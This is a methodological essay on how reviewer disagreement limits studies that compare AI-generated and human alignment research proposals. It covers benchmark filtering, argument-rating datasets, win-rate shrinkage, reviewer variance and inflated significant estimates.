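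This is some evidence that discussion helps, but averaging was unlikely to help much anyway. If two reviewers agree 59% of the time, averaging one of them with an equally good partner should raise agreement with a third reviewer to only about 61%, a gain too small to detect in 44 comparisons. The averages also used confidence ratings from before the discussion, whereas reviewers who talked could lower theirs. A better test would measure agreement on the same comparisons before and after discussion, regardless of how the reviewers' confidence changed.

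Baig and colleagues also point out that all seven reviewers who still had strong confidence in some judgments after discussion had higher agreement on those judgments. But one of the seven supplied 30 of the 58 comparisons, and that reviewer's agreement was only 62%, compared with 59% across all of their solo judgments. The other six agreed with the opposing pair on about 21 of their 28 comparisons, and four of them had only two to four comparisons each.

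The best evidence that discussion helps comes from large score differences. When strongly confident reviewers scored two proposals at least two points apart, they agreed with the other pair in 12 of 26 cases before discussion and 15 of 18 after it. Chance alone would rarely produce a change that big, though this is the most striking result among many possible subgroups. Here too, most of the change came from disagreements falling from 14 to 3.

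### How TASTE reached 77%

Baig and colleagues used this pattern to build the benchmark. They kept a pair of proposals only if one reviewer had strong confidence in both scores after discussion and the two scores were at least two points apart. That reviewer's preference became the correct answer. Among proposals for the same prompt, the two-point rule raised agreement from 68% to 83% but left only 18 comparisons.

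They obtained more pairs by comparing proposals written for different prompts. Often no other reviewer had scored both, so they combined scores from different people. Suppose the first reviewer gave proposal P a 4 and proposal Q a 2. The two reviewers from the opposing pair on P's prompt gave it 2 and 4, and those on Q's prompt gave it 2 and 3. That allows four comparisons:

| Score for P | Score for Q | Result |
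|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | tie, left out |
| 2 | 3 | disagrees |
| 4 | 2 | agrees |
| 4 | 3 | agrees |

The estimated agreement for this pair is two out of three. For pairs from different prompts, the two-point rule raised agreement from 64% to 79%.

The rules produced 166 pairs, but four proposals each appeared in 21 to 40 of them. If reviewers generally agree that one proposal is poor, every pair containing it will show agreement, so 40 pairs that share a proposal provide much less evidence than 40 pairs with no proposals in common. Baig and colleagues therefore allowed each proposal at most ten appearances, which left 92 pairs drawn from 50 proposals. The other reviewers gave only ties on seven of these pairs. On the remaining 85, they agreed with the correct answers 77% of the time. By majority vote, they agreed with the correct answer on 63 pairs, disagreed with it on 16 and split evenly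 on 6.

The agreement rate depends somewhat on which pairs are included. When Baig and colleagues chose at random which surplus pairs to drop, agreement ranged from 70% to 82%. Removing every pair that contained one of the four common proposals left 52 pairs with agreement of about 70%, which implies agreement of nearly 90% on the removed pairs. Two reviewers also provided most of the 92 correct answers, one giving 38 and the other 27.

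Baig and colleagues believe 77% is slightly too low, because combining scores from different people lets differences in leniency create false disagreements. In a stricter check on the 50 pairs where another reviewer had scored both proposals, they found 83% agreement. But 77% may also be too high, because they tested their filters on the same judgments they used to build the benchmark, so some of the filters' apparent success may be luck that wouldn't recur with new reviewers.

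They also collected judgments on 24 other prompts, using a slightly different method of generating proposals and only four of the ten reviewers. Agreement was much lower, which they took as a sign of lower-quality data, so they left these judgments out of the benchmark. They may be right about the quality, but excluding a batch because its reviewers disagreed also raises agreement in the remaining data.

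### Filters keep the easy cases

Filtering by confidence can raise agreement a lot without improving anyone's judgment. Suppose a study has 100 pairs of outputs. In 20 of them, one output is clearly better, and reviewers agree 90% of the time. The other 80 are close, and reviewers agree only half the time. The filter keeps 16 of the clear pairs and 8 of the close ones.

| Pairs | Clear | Close | Agreement |
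|---|---|---|---|
| All | 20 | 80 | 58% |
| Kept | 16 | 8 | 77% |
| Dropped | 4 | 72 | 52% |

The kept pairs give a truthful 77%, but that figure tells us nothing about the 76 dropped pairs, where reviewers are practically guessing.

TASTE's filters are much stricter. Four reviewers could each compare three pairs of proposals on each of the 45 prompts, for 540 possible judgments. Only 19 met both the confidence rule and the two-point rule.

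Experts also agreed more when differences were clearer in *Learning to Predict Future-Aligned Research Proposals with Language Models* (2026), a study outside alignment. When they compared a specially trained model's proposals with ones derived from published human papers, the differences were often subtle, and they were unanimous on only 5–12% of comparisons. Their preferences were clearer when the alternatives came from a model that had only been prompted, and they were unanimous on 27–32% of those comparisons.

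Baig and colleagues filtered to get pairs with a clearly preferred proposal. That makes sense for a benchmark, because it would be unfair to mark an AI model wrong on a question that divides experts. Their method also avoids circularity, because they filter using only the first reviewer's confidence and scores and then measure agreement with other people.

A comparison of AI-assisted and unassisted research can't discard most of its outputs this way, because the close cases are part of the result. For such a study, 53% or 49% is a better guide to agreement than 77%. Baig and colleagues found agreement of around 50% when reviewers compared human-written and AI-written proposals without discussion or confidence ratings. Filtering by confidence could also bias the comparison. If reviewers are less sure about AI-assisted work, perhaps because it is polished but unfamiliar, the filter removes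 more of it, and the work that remains is unrepresentative.

### Rating arguments instead of conclusions

Cooper and colleagues tried to reduce disagreement by changing what reviewers judge. They focus on conceptual questions, which have no accessible correct answer or accepted method for finding one, but on which people can make progress by arguing. Their main thesis is that people agree more easily about the quality of an argument than about its conclusion, especially when they can see what the argument responds to.

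Suppose Alice proposes utilitarianism, the view that the right action is the one with the best consequences for overall well-being. Bob objects that it has problems in a universe with infinite well-being. People who disagree about utilitarianism can still agree that his objection is reasonable if Alice ignored infinite cases and almost irrelevant if she explicitly limited her claim to finite ones.

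The dataset consists of texts that state or defend a position, critiques of those texts, and expert ratings of the critiques. The position texts range from one line to many pages. Raters score each critique from 0 to 1 on overall quality and on six narrower criteria: centrality (how much the position depends on the claims under attack), strength (how successfully the critique attacks those claims), correctness, clarity, irrelevant content, and whether the critique sticks to a single issue.

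To measure agreement, the team ran a rating test on 52 randomly chosen critiques of 19 positions. Four people rated all 52, a fifth rated the first 43 and a sixth the first 23. They rated without seeing one another's scores, then discussed disagreements and updated their scores during seven to eight hours in two meetings and some further discussion in writing. They were told to change a rating only for reasons to do with the critique itself, not merely because others disagreed.

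Cooper and colleagues report how far each rater was from the average of everyone's final ratings. The overall score counts for half of this distance, and the narrower criteria count for the rest. A distance of 0.1 is roughly a tenth of the scale.

| Ratings | Distance from the final average |
|---|---|
| All raters, before discussion | 0.081 to 0.127 |
| All raters, after discussion | 0.058 to 0.069 |
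| Emery Cooper, first ratings | 0.123 |
| Emery Cooper, after checking them alone | 0.077 |
| GPT-5, the best AI judge at the time | 0.169 |

The raters' scores were fairly close at the start and closer at the end. The final distances slightly understate the disagreement, because each rater's own score is part of the average. With four raters, someone who is 0.08 from the average of the other three is only 0.06 from the average of all four. Individual raters also differ more from each other than from an average. Cooper and Caspar Oesterheld both rated 209 critiques in the full dataset, and Oesterheld's ratings were 0.139 from Cooper's first ratings.

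Cooper's figures suggest that rechecking ratings alone can produce much of the improvement seen after discussion. Before seeing anyone else's ratings, she rechecked most of hers, which reduced their distance from the final average from 0.123 to 0.077. Since every rater ended between 0.058 and 0.069, the recheck accounts for at least 70% of her total improvement. She could consult AI judges' ratings during the recheck, but felt that they helped little compared with the checking itself. This is only one person, and the margins of error are wide (0.028 either way on her first ratings). Still, TASTE's reviewers also looked at the proposals again when they met their partners, and no comparison group reread them alone, so the study can't separate the effect of discussion from the effect of rereading.

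### The disagreements that remained

By the end of the meetings, most of the large disagreements had shrunk to 0.3 or less between any two raters, but three stayed large. In one of these, the raters interpreted the text differently and still found each other's interpretations implausible.

Another concerned a critique that used an example to appeal to intuition. The position being critiqued was that poverty doesn't reduce a person's freedom, because only active interference by others can. The critic compared a person born without legs to a person whose government removes their legs at birth. The critic argued that since both live with the same constraint, it would be strange to call only the second unfree to walk. One rater gave the critique 0.35 overall, and the others gave 0.70, 0.70 and 0.78.

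In the last case, the position was that the state should make every residential district match the country's ethnic proportions, if necessary by relocating households. The critique was that people have a right to choose where and with whom they live. The raters disagreed about whether the position already accounted for this obvious objection. Their overall scores were 0.13, 0.40, 0.45 and 0.70.

More discussion might never settle the last two, since the raters still differed after they understood each other. Yet Cooper and colleagues report that views about conclusions caused much less disagreement than differences of interpretation. They also describe a critique whose strength the raters largely agreed on, even though they held opposite views about whether its conclusion was true. They conclude that rating arguments substantially reduces subjectivity but can't eliminate it.

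The rating test supports part of this conclusion by showing that these raters could agree fairly well about arguments. But nobody measured how well they agreed about conclusions, so the test doesn't show that they agreed more about arguments. Apart from the single critique just mentioned, the evidence for that comparison is more general. For example, Cooper and colleagues note that philosophers have settled few major debates, although both sides often recognise the same arguments as important.

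The material may also have made agreement easier. Critiques by AI models were mostly weak, and the team's own long critiques were almost always strong. Cooper and colleagues acknowledge that it was often obvious when an AI model had written a critique, even though the rating form hid the source. They also found scores near the ends of the scale easier to justify than scores in the middle. TASTE's reviewers scored proposals that had already survived several rounds of selection, which may have made agreement harder.

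The dataset has since grown to 1,461 arguments with 2,140 ratings. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* that a perfect AI judge would score about 85 out of 100 on it, because the human ratings are noisy. The score is 100 times the correlation between the AI judge's overall ratings and the average human ratings (Epoch AI). If a perfect judge's correlation would be 0.85, the human ratings have a reliability of 0.85², or about 0.72.

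That is far above the 0.3 for a conference review, probably in part because the arguments varied widely in quality. If their quality had varied half as much, the same raters' reliability would have been about 0.39.

### What discussion costs

Scores are no longer independent after a discussion, so averaging them removes less error than it appears to. Suppose two pairs of reviewers score one proposal. The first pair gives it 2 and 4, and the second gives it 3 and 5. Each pair then discusses the proposal and settles on its own average, which is 3 for the first pair and 4 for the second.

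| | Scores | Mean | Standard error if all four count separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before discussion | 2, 4, 3, 5 | 3.5 | 0.65 |
| After discussion | 3, 3, 4, 4 | 3.5 | 0.29 |

The reviewers have learned nothing about the proposal and the mean is unchanged, but the standard error has fallen by more than half. This lower standard error is wrong because there are now only two independent scores. Treating each pair as one observation gives a standard error of 0.5.

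TASTE avoids this error in its agreement figures by comparing each reviewer with the other two. Cooper and colleagues' final figures lack this protection because all the raters took part in the same discussions. A group can settle on an interpretation that a second group would reject. The instruction to change ratings only for good reasons guards against simple conformity, but raters who hear the same persuasive mistake can all adopt it for what seem like good reasons. The team could test for this by having a second group independently rate and discuss the same 52 critiques.

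In the meantime, the team keeps every original rating alongside the revised one, so other researchers can see how far discussion moved each rating. A study of AI-assisted research should do the same. The original ratings could then be used to measure disagreement, and the revised ones might give a better estimate of quality.

Discussion also takes a lot of reviewer time. TASTE's reviewers worked in pairs and spent about four minutes each discussing a proposal, or eight minutes combined. Cooper and colleagues' meetings took more than half an hour of combined time per critique, since at least four people attended for seven to eight hours. A first rating took another 5 to 15 minutes for a short text, and some critiques took over 30 minutes to rate, according to the team's announcement, *Conceptual reasoning dataset v0.1 available*. When reviewer time is limited, the alternative to discussion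 is usually to add reviewers, whose errors would be independent. Neither team compared the two options using the same amount of reviewer time.

### Who the reviewers were

Both panels were small and drew on a narrow set of people. TASTE's ten reviewers came from two organizations, judged proposals for one Anthropic fellowship programme, and followed detailed instructions about what its mentors would value. Their 53% figure therefore reflects little of the disagreement that might exist between researchers who run experiments on language models and researchers who work on mathematical theory. A wider panel might agree less, or it might agree more if its members reviewed only topics they knew well.

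Baig and colleagues acknowledge that their reviewers may not represent other safety researchers and sometimes judged areas outside their expertise. They argue that keeping only strong-confidence judgments reduces the second problem. For future studies, they recommend assigning reviewers to their narrower areas of expertise. This should reduce mistakes, but it also changes whose average opinion defines underlying quality. Interpretability researchers may rate interpretability proposals more consistently than a mixed panel, but they may also share a higher opinion of interpretability.

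Cooper and colleagues' raters were even closer to the project. The four who rated every critique in the test are all authors of the paper, and they used a long rubric their own team had developed. This probably helped them agree, and outsiders using the same rubric might agree less. Cooper and colleagues accept that different raters could have produced different results, especially on how often views about conclusions cause disagreement.

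Emery Cooper rated all but 16 of the 1,461 arguments in the 2026 version of the dataset, and most had no second rating. In the rating test, several colleagues' ratings were close to hers on a small sample, but an AI model that scores well on the dataset has mainly learned to predict one careful rater's judgments. Only a small minority of the early data concerned AI safety or decision theory, so the rating test may provide little evidence of how much raters agree on alignment arguments.

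### Alignment journals and grant rounds

Scores from real reviews would be a useful check on both studies, but alignment funders, workshops and the Alignment Journal don't appear to have published figures on how often their reviewers agree.

The journal pays its reviewers and publishes a summary of the reviews with each paper. Its founders planned, in *An Alignment Journal*, for one reviewer to write a public account of each accepted paper's strengths, weaknesses and caveats. This account may tell readers what worried the reviewers, but it doesn't replace their separate scores. It also covers only accepted papers, where restriction of range would make agreement look low. The journal's front page shows two or three reviewer slots for each paper under review, so its editors could calculate agreement across all submissions once they have enough.

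Funders' scores can be harder to interpret. *Our grantmaking process*, a page apparently from the AI Risk Mitigation Fund, describes how a lead assessor writes an evaluation of each application and scores it from −5 to +5. Other fund managers read the evaluation before giving their own scores, and the fund approves applications whose average score passes a threshold. This is a sensible way to share expertise, but the later scores aren't independent of the first, so high agreement could mean that the managers judge alike or that they defer to the lead assessor.

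The Long-Term Future Fund's *April 2019 grant recommendations* (2019) came from a mix of independent voting and consensus discussion. Independent votes would be much more informative, provided the fund recorded them before the discussion and published those on rejected applications too.

Even with such records, a small funder or a new journal would need years to measure reviewer agreement precisely. It takes about 400 independent comparisons to reliably distinguish pairwise agreement of 53% from 60%, which correspond to reliabilities of 0.1 and 0.3.

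## What disagreement does to a measured difference

Purely random reviewer error leaves the expected difference between two mean scores unchanged, though it makes any single estimate less certain. It also shrinks standardized differences and win rates toward no effect, and collecting more outputs doesn't correct this.

Suppose a study has two AI-assisted outputs with underlying quality of 5 and 7, and two unassisted ones with 4 and 6. One reviewer scores each output once, and a coin toss decides whether each score comes out one point too high or one point too low. The true difference in means is 1. The four coins can land in 16 equally likely ways:

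| Measured difference in means | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ways out of 16 | 1 | 4 | 6 | 4 | 1 |

The measured difference averages exactly 1 over all 16 cases, so the errors introduce no bias. But in 5 of those cases, the AI-assisted outputs look no better than the unassisted ones.

Reviewer error does change the expected win rate. On underlying quality, the AI-assisted output is better in three of the four possible pairings, a win rate of 75%. The 7 still always beats the 4 after the coin tosses, because the gap is too large for the errors to reverse. In each of the other three pairings, the outputs are one point apart and the reviewer gets the order wrong a quarter of the time. The expected win rate is therefore (100% + 75% + 75% + 25%) / 4, or 69%. Repeating the study many times would make the estimate more precise, but it would still center on 69% rather than 75%.

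The raw difference is reliable only if reviewers' errors are as likely to raise a score as to lower it. Near the ends of a scale they aren't, because nobody can overrate an output that deserves a 10 out of 10. The difference is also biased if reviewers share a taste for polished prose and one condition's outputs are more polished, and adding reviewers doesn't reduce that bias.

### Standardized differences

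Researchers often divide a difference in means by the standard deviation within each condition, and call the result *d*. This lets them compare studies that used different scales. Let *D* be the difference in mean quality, *Q* the variance of underlying quality within a condition and *E* the variance of the error in a score. The true *d* is *D*/√*Q*, but a study can only divide by the spread of the scores, which gives *D*/√(*Q* + *E*). Since reliability is *Q*/(*Q* + *E*),

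**observed *d* = true *d* × √reliability**

In the coin-toss example, *Q* and *E* are both 1, so reliability is 0.5 and a true *d* of 1 becomes 0.71.

For an 80% chance of a statistically significant result at the usual 5% level, a study needs about 15.7/*d*² outputs per condition, where *d* is the measured difference, so the number needed is proportional to 1/reliability. This table assumes a true *d* of 0.5 and a reliability of 0.4 for one reviewer, and uses the Spearman–Brown formula for several reviewers.

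| Reviewers per output | Reliability | Observed *d* | Outputs per condition | Total reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect scores | 1.00 | 0.50 | 63 | – |
| One | 0.40 | 0.32 | 157 | 314 |
| Two | 0.57 | 0.38 | 110 | 440 |
| Four | 0.73 | 0.43 | 87 | 696 |

Using four reviewers per output instead of one saves 140 outputs across the two conditions but requires 382 more reviews. This reduces the total work if producing an output takes more work than about three reviews, as it usually does in research. The human ideas in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* each took 5.5 hours to write and 32 minutes to review. A reliability of 0.4 is optimistic for alignment proposals. At 0.1, which is roughly what TASTE's 53% agreement implies, the study would need 628 outputs per condition with one reviewer and 205 with four.

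The table also shows why standardized differences can be hard to compare across studies. Two teams could study identical outputs and report *d* values of 0.32 and 0.43 only because the second team hired more reviewers.

Dividing the observed *d* by √reliability reverses the shrinkage but adds no evidence. It multiplies the standard error by the same factor, so a result that wasn't significant before still isn't. Any uncertainty about the reliability also makes the corrected estimate less certain. An observed *d* of 0.2 becomes 0.37 if reliability is 0.3 and 0.63 if it's 0.1, and a small study may not have enough data to distinguish those two reliabilities.

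### Win rates

For win rates, pairwise agreement can take the place of reliability, assuming that reviewers err independently of each other, are equally likely to get any pair wrong, and are no more likely to err in favor of one condition than the other.

A reviewer prefers the output that is truly better with probability *c*. Two reviewers agree if both are right or both are wrong, so pairwise agreement is *a* = *c*² + (1 − *c*)². Rearranging gives 2*a* − 1 = (2*c* − 1)², so we can work out how often reviewers are right from how often they agree, without an answer key.

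If the AI-assisted output is truly better in a share *w* of pairs, reviewers will prefer it in a share *wc* + (1 − *w*)(1 − *c*). The distance of that share from 50% is (*w* − 50%) × (2*c* − 1). Substituting for *c*,

**observed win rate − 50% = (true win rate − 50%) × √(2*a* − 1)**

At 53% agreement, reviewers are right about 62% of the time and the shrinkage factor is √0.06, or 0.245. Suppose the AI-assisted output is better in 70 pairs out of 100. Reviewers will correctly prefer it in about 44 of those 70 and wrongly prefer it in about 11 of the other 30, so a true win rate of 70% is measured as about 55%. The last column gives the number of independent pairs needed for an 80% chance of distinguishing the result from 50%.

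| Pairwise agreement | Reviewer picks the better output | Observed win rate (true rate 70%) | Pairs needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 70% | 47 |
| 80% | 89% | 65% | 80 |
| 61% | 73% | 59% | about 220 |
| 53% | 62% | 55% | about 800 |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | no number is enough |

The shrinkage depends heavily on the assumption that all pairs are equally hard. Suppose instead that 6% of pairs are so clear that reviewers always get them right, and that reviewers guess on the other 94%. Agreement is again 53%, but if the AI-assisted outputs win 70% of both kinds of pair, the observed win rate is only 51%. The formula can also err in the other direction. If quality and errors follow normal distributions, the condition that wins more often also tends to win by more, and reviewers rarely reverse large gaps. A true 70% would then look like about 56%. The formula is a good guide to how severe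 the shrinkage is, but I wouldn't trust a corrected win rate to the nearest few points.

A large study can still rank systems when its reviewers often disagree. *Ideation Arena* (2026) is a leaderboard of AI-generated research ideas based on over 6,000 head-to-head votes by experts. The experts agreed on overall quality only 56.8% of the time, which would shrink a true 70% win rate to a measured rate of about 57%. Yet leaderboards recalculated from random halves of the experts had an average rank correlation of 0.98 with the full one. That figure is somewhat inflated because each half's votes also count toward the full leaderboard, but thousands of votes can clearly average out a lot of noise. The ranking can therefore be right even though the gaps between systems look much smaller than they are.

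(The leaderboard's developers also report a Krippendorff's alpha of about 0.60, which is hard to reconcile with 56.8%. For two equally common choices, alpha is roughly 2*a* − 1, or 0.14. They counted ties as half votes, which complicates the comparison, but the lower figure is more in line with other studies.)

### When both figures are 50%

Separately from the TASTE benchmark, Baig and colleagues paraphrased human-written alignment proposals and had safety researchers compare them with proposals from their AI system. The proposals were about 500 words long, and the AI ones won about 50% of the time. This could mean that the AI system matched the human researchers.

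These reviewers agreed with each other only about 50% of the time. At exactly 50%, the shrinkage factor is zero, so the expected win rate is 50% whether the AI proposals are truly better in 10% of pairs or in 90%. We would see the same result if the proposals were equally good or if reviewers had tossed coins, so it isn't evidence for or against equal quality.

Baig and colleagues also attribute the result mostly to noise, and a second comparison supports this reading a little. They compared proposals from their AI system, which used an elaborate series of prompts and filters, with proposals from the same model without that help. The win rate was again about 50%, and so was reviewer agreement. The prompts and filters may have achieved nothing, but reviewers who were guessing would have produced the same result.

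A better check would include some proposals that everyone involved knows are poor. If reviewers can pick those out, we at least know that they would notice a large difference, but otherwise we can't learn anything from a 50% win rate elsewhere in the study.

No formula can reliably correct the win rate in such data. Suppose the observed win rate had been 52%. The corrected rate would be 58% if the true agreement were 53%, 64% if it were 51%, and 70% if it were 50.5%. No study of this size can measure agreement that precisely. If the measured agreement fell below 50%, the formula would require the square root of a negative number.

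Baig and colleagues adjusted their prompts to give the competing proposals a similar style, and they worried that these constraints favored the AI side by limiting which ideas could fit. Removing the proposals they thought had benefited made no difference, but with so much noise, the effect of any bias probably wouldn't have shown.

In a more realistic test in December 2025, they also entered two AI-written proposals in the selection round for an Anthropic fellowship programme, without telling the selectors. They had picked the two from 40 candidates and lightly edited them. The other proposals came from researchers at Anthropic, Redwood Research (a non-profit AI safety group) and the UK's AI Security Institute. One AI proposal ranked 37th of 74 and the other ranked last, and nobody noticed that an AI model had written them.

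Two ranks are very little evidence that the AI proposals were worse, since two proposals placed at random would have an average rank at least that poor about 13% of the time. Baig and colleagues call the trial anecdotal. Together with other feedback, it led them to believe that AI generation followed by human selection can produce proposals that researchers find comparable to human ones in reviews of up to 30 minutes. They add that this partly reflects the limits of such quick reviews.

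### Research ideas before and after execution

*Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, the largest blinded comparison of human and AI research ideas, shows how the same amount of noise can leave one result intact and another almost uninformative. Forty-nine researchers each wrote an idea about prompting language models, on one of seven topics such as safety, coding or factuality. For each idea, an AI system wrote another on the same topic. For a third set, one of the study's authors picked 49 AI ideas by hand. A language model rewrote all the ideas in a uniform style, and 79 reviewers wrote 298 reviews, two to four per idea. Each reviewer saw at least one human idea and one AI idea.

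The reviewers had detailed definitions for every score, but agreement was low. The study's authors split each idea's reviewers in half, used one half to identify the top and bottom quarters of the ideas, and checked whether the other half agreed. They did so 56.1% of the time, compared with 66.0% for NeurIPS 2021 papers and 71.9% for ICLR 2024 papers on the same measure. (It only considers the extremes, so it isn't the *a* in the formula above.)

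Two later analyses of the novelty scores, both using the 98 ideas from the human condition and the main AI condition, allow a better estimate of reliability. Yu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Ground, Iterate, Trace*, repeatedly split each idea's reviews into two halves and found an average correlation of 0.26 between them. The Spearman–Brown formula then gives a reliability of about 0.42 for an idea's full set of reviews (2.3 on average), or about 0.23 for a single review. *Navigating Ideation Space* (2026) reports a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.24 to 0.26 for single reviews, depending on how it treats the scale, and a typical gap of 1.8 points on a ten-point scale between two reviewers of the same idea. Yu and colleagues estimate a lower reliability for feasibility, 0.22 for the full set of reviews, with a confidence interval that includes zero.

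Despite this noise, the AI ideas scored significantly higher on novelty. When each idea counted as one observation, the AI ideas averaged 5.62 and the human ideas 4.86 (p = 0.03). The hand-picked AI ideas averaged 5.78. Dividing the 0.76-point difference between the first two averages by the spread of the ideas' average scores gives an observed *d* of 0.57, and correcting for a reliability of 0.42 raises it to about 0.9. But the confidence interval for that reliability runs from 0.11 to 0.61, so the corrected figure could be anywhere from 0.7 to 1.7. That range doesn't include uncertainty in the novelty difference itself.

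The result for overall quality is weak evidence about whether AI or human ideas are better. The AI ideas scored only slightly higher, and the study describes the two as comparable on everything except novelty. Its most complete model, which allows for differences between reviewers, ideas and topics, estimates an AI advantage of 0.14 points on a ten-point scale, with a standard error of 0.29 and a 95% confidence interval from −0.44 to 0.71. That interval is wide compared with the variation between ideas, since the same model estimates that overall quality within a condition has a standard deviation of only about 0.5 points. The data are therefore compatible with an AI advantage of more than one standard deviation of quality or a human advantage nearly that large.

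The model also estimates a variance of 1.07 in reviewer leniency for overall scores, four times the variance between ideas. An idea's score therefore depends more on who reviewed it than on which idea it was. Because every reviewer scored both human and AI ideas, much of the difference in leniency cancels when the two groups are compared.

In the follow-up, Si and colleagues had researchers carry out 19 human ideas and 24 AI ideas, assigned at random within each researcher's preferred topics. Each project took 103 hours on average and produced a short paper and code. The human ideas scored higher overall, but the difference wasn't significant when each project counted as one observation. With so few projects, that isn't surprising. If one review has a reliability of 0.3 and each project gets four reviews, a study needs about 100 projects per condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a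 true *d* of 0.5. Those 200 or so projects would take over 20,000 hours.

The clearest result in the follow-up concerns the change in each idea's score between the two studies.

| Overall score | Human ideas | AI ideas | Human minus AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before execution | 4.60 | 5.38 | −0.79 |
| After execution | 3.97 | 3.41 | 0.56 |
| Change | −0.63 | −1.98 | 1.35 |

The difference in the last row is significant (p = 0.004). Si and colleagues explain that comparing changes removes the variation in quality between ideas. This is generally a good strategy, but subtracting one noisy score from another also adds the noise of both. If the two scores are equally variable, subtraction reduces the total variance only when their correlation is above 0.5, and Si and colleagues report mostly weak correlations. The result is probably clearer mainly because the difference is larger, since it adds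 the AI ideas' early lead of 0.79 to their later deficit of 0.56.

Some of that early lead may have been luck. The 24 AI ideas had a higher average score before execution than either set of AI ideas in the original study. If random error caused some of that excess, new reviewers would have tended to give that much less even if nobody had carried out the projects. This probably explains only a small part of the 1.35 points, because the excess was 0.55 points at most and some of it presumably reflects better ideas. Reviewers also had real information the second time, including whether the methods worked.

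The weak correlations themselves don't show that the first reviewers had failed to identify the promising ideas. Noise shrinks a correlation twice, once for each measure:

**observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of first measure × reliability of second measure)**

With reliabilities of 0.42 before execution and 0.63 after it, scores for ideas and for finished projects would correlate at only about 0.5, even if the true quality of the two were perfectly correlated.

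### When reviewers are also a sample

The discussion so far has treated only the outputs as a sample, but a study's reviewers are also a sample from a larger population, and they may differ in how they rate the two conditions. One reviewer might score AI-assisted work half a point higher than unassisted work of the same underlying quality, and another half a point lower (the next section explains why). The physics proposals in a study by Liu and colleagues, which appears on the website of Kavli IPMU, a research institute in Japan, show how this affects a comparison.

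Liu and colleagues had four human reviewers and two AI models score the same 32 plans. The human reviewers scored the AI and human plans almost equally. Claude Opus 4.8 gave the AI plans an average of 4.47 and the human plans 3.59, while ChatGPT Pro 5.5 gave them 4.41 and 3.47. Collecting more plans wouldn't have brought the models' scores closer to the human reviewers' scores. A study that used only Claude would have found an advantage of 0.88 points for the AI plans and could have reported it very precisely.

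Human reviewers presumably differ from each other less than they differ from AI models, but four is still a small sample. Suppose a study has *n* outputs per condition and *m* reviewers, each output gets *k* reviews, and each reviewer scores the same number of outputs from both conditions. Then

**variance of the measured difference = 2*Q*/*n* + *G*/*m* + 2*E*/(*nk*)**

*Q* is again the variance of underlying quality within a condition. *G* is the variance of reviewers' personal gaps, where a personal gap is how much more or less a reviewer favors AI-assisted work than the average reviewer does. *E* is now the remaining variance in a single score, which comes from random error and stable disagreement about individual outputs. It excludes leniency, which cancels in this design.

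The number of outputs affects every term except the middle one. Suppose *Q* = 1, *E* = 1.5 and *G* = 0.25, so that a typical reviewer's personal gap is half a point.

| Outputs per condition | Reviewers | Reviews per output | From outputs | From personal gaps | From other error | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4 | 4 | 0.100 | 0.063 | 0.038 | 0.45 |
| 40 | 4 | 4 | 0.050 | 0.063 | 0.019 | 0.36 |
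| 1,000 | 4 | 4 | 0.002 | 0.063 | 0.001 | 0.26 |
| 40 | 20 | 4 | 0.050 | 0.013 | 0.019 | 0.29 |

With four reviewers, the standard error cannot fall below 0.25, however many outputs they read. A study with 20 reviewers and 40 outputs per condition is nearly as precise as one with four reviewers and 1,000 outputs per condition, and it needs 320 reviews instead of 8,000. The second and fourth rows use the same number of reviews, so spreading the reviews among more people improves the estimate without adding to the workload.

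If different reviewers score each condition, their leniency no longer cancels. It adds 4*L*/*m* to the variance of the measured difference, where *L* is the variance of leniency and *m* is the number of reviewers, split evenly between the conditions. With the leniency variance of 1.07 from the ideas study and eight reviewers, that term alone gives a standard error of 0.73 points.

Ordinary analyses often leave out reviewers' personal preferences for AI or human plans. If we calculate the gap between AI and human plans for each of the eight physics projects and get a standard error from the spread of those gaps, a preference shared by the four reviewers won't affect the standard error, because it shifts all eight gaps by the same amount. The resulting interval is therefore much more informative about how these four reviewers would score other projects than about how other physicists would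 score them. Even this narrower interval is wide. If the scores of the human and AI plans vary independently across projects, the 95% interval is about half a point either way.

Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their reviewers often disagreed and that the panel's average is noisy. They put more weight on a correlation of −0.95 between the score of a project's human plan and the AI plans' lead over it, which they take to mean that the AI plans did best where the human plan was weak. Some of that is surely true, but the human plan's score is part of both quantities. If error lowers that score by half a point, the AI lead grows by half a point. With the spreads they report, the correlation would be about −0.9 even if the AI and human plans' scores were unrelated.

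The ideas study is much less exposed to personal gaps, because 70 of its reviewers scored both human ideas and ideas from the main AI condition. Even if their personal gaps had a standard deviation of a full point, the gaps would add a standard error of only about 0.12. *G* can be estimated when reviewers score several outputs from each condition. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026) does this for consumer product ideas, using a model that lets the difference between human and AI ideas vary from person to person. Each person rated 40 ideas without knowing their source. The human ideas still scored about four points out of 100 higher for novelty than the better of two sets from GPT-4.

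### Why significant results exaggerate

Noise shrinks standardized effects on average over all studies, but a significant estimate from a small, noisy study may still be too large. An estimate in such a study has to be large to be significant, and readers often see only the significant results. *Measurement Error and the Replication Crisis* (Loken and Gelman, 2017) therefore criticizes the inference that an effect that was significant despite the noise must really be even bigger than it looks.

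If the true difference between two conditions is 0.5 points and quality has a standard deviation of 1 point, then with 20 outputs per condition and one review each at reliability 0.4, the standard error of the estimated difference is also 0.5 points. An estimate must exceed 0.98 points to be significant, so even an estimate of exactly 0.5 points would not be.

| Outputs per condition | Reliability | Chance of significance | Average size of significant estimates (truth: 0.5) |
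|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.0 | 35% | 0.83 |
| 20 | 0.4 | 17% | 1.25 |
| 20 | 0.1 | 8% | 2.39 |
| 157 | 0.4 | 80% | 0.56 |

*Beyond Power Calculations* (Gelman and Carlin, 2014) calls this exaggeration a type M error, for magnitude, and calls a significant estimate with the wrong sign a type S error. In the third row, about 9% of the significant results would favor the wrong condition.

Correcting for attenuation makes the exaggeration worse. In the second row, the average significant result has an observed *d* of about 0.79, already above the true 0.5. Dividing by √0.4 raises it to 1.25. The correction is right on average across all studies, but applying it only to significant ones enlarges estimates that are already too large.

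The problem largely disappears when a study is big enough, as the last row shows, or when researchers decide in advance which comparison matters and publish it whatever the result. The danger is greater when they score several criteria and emphasize whichever one is significant. The ideas study compared two sets of AI ideas with human ideas on five criteria, making ten comparisons. The researchers corrected for multiple comparisons, and the difference in novelty was significant for both sets whether they analyzed the data by review, by idea or by reviewer.

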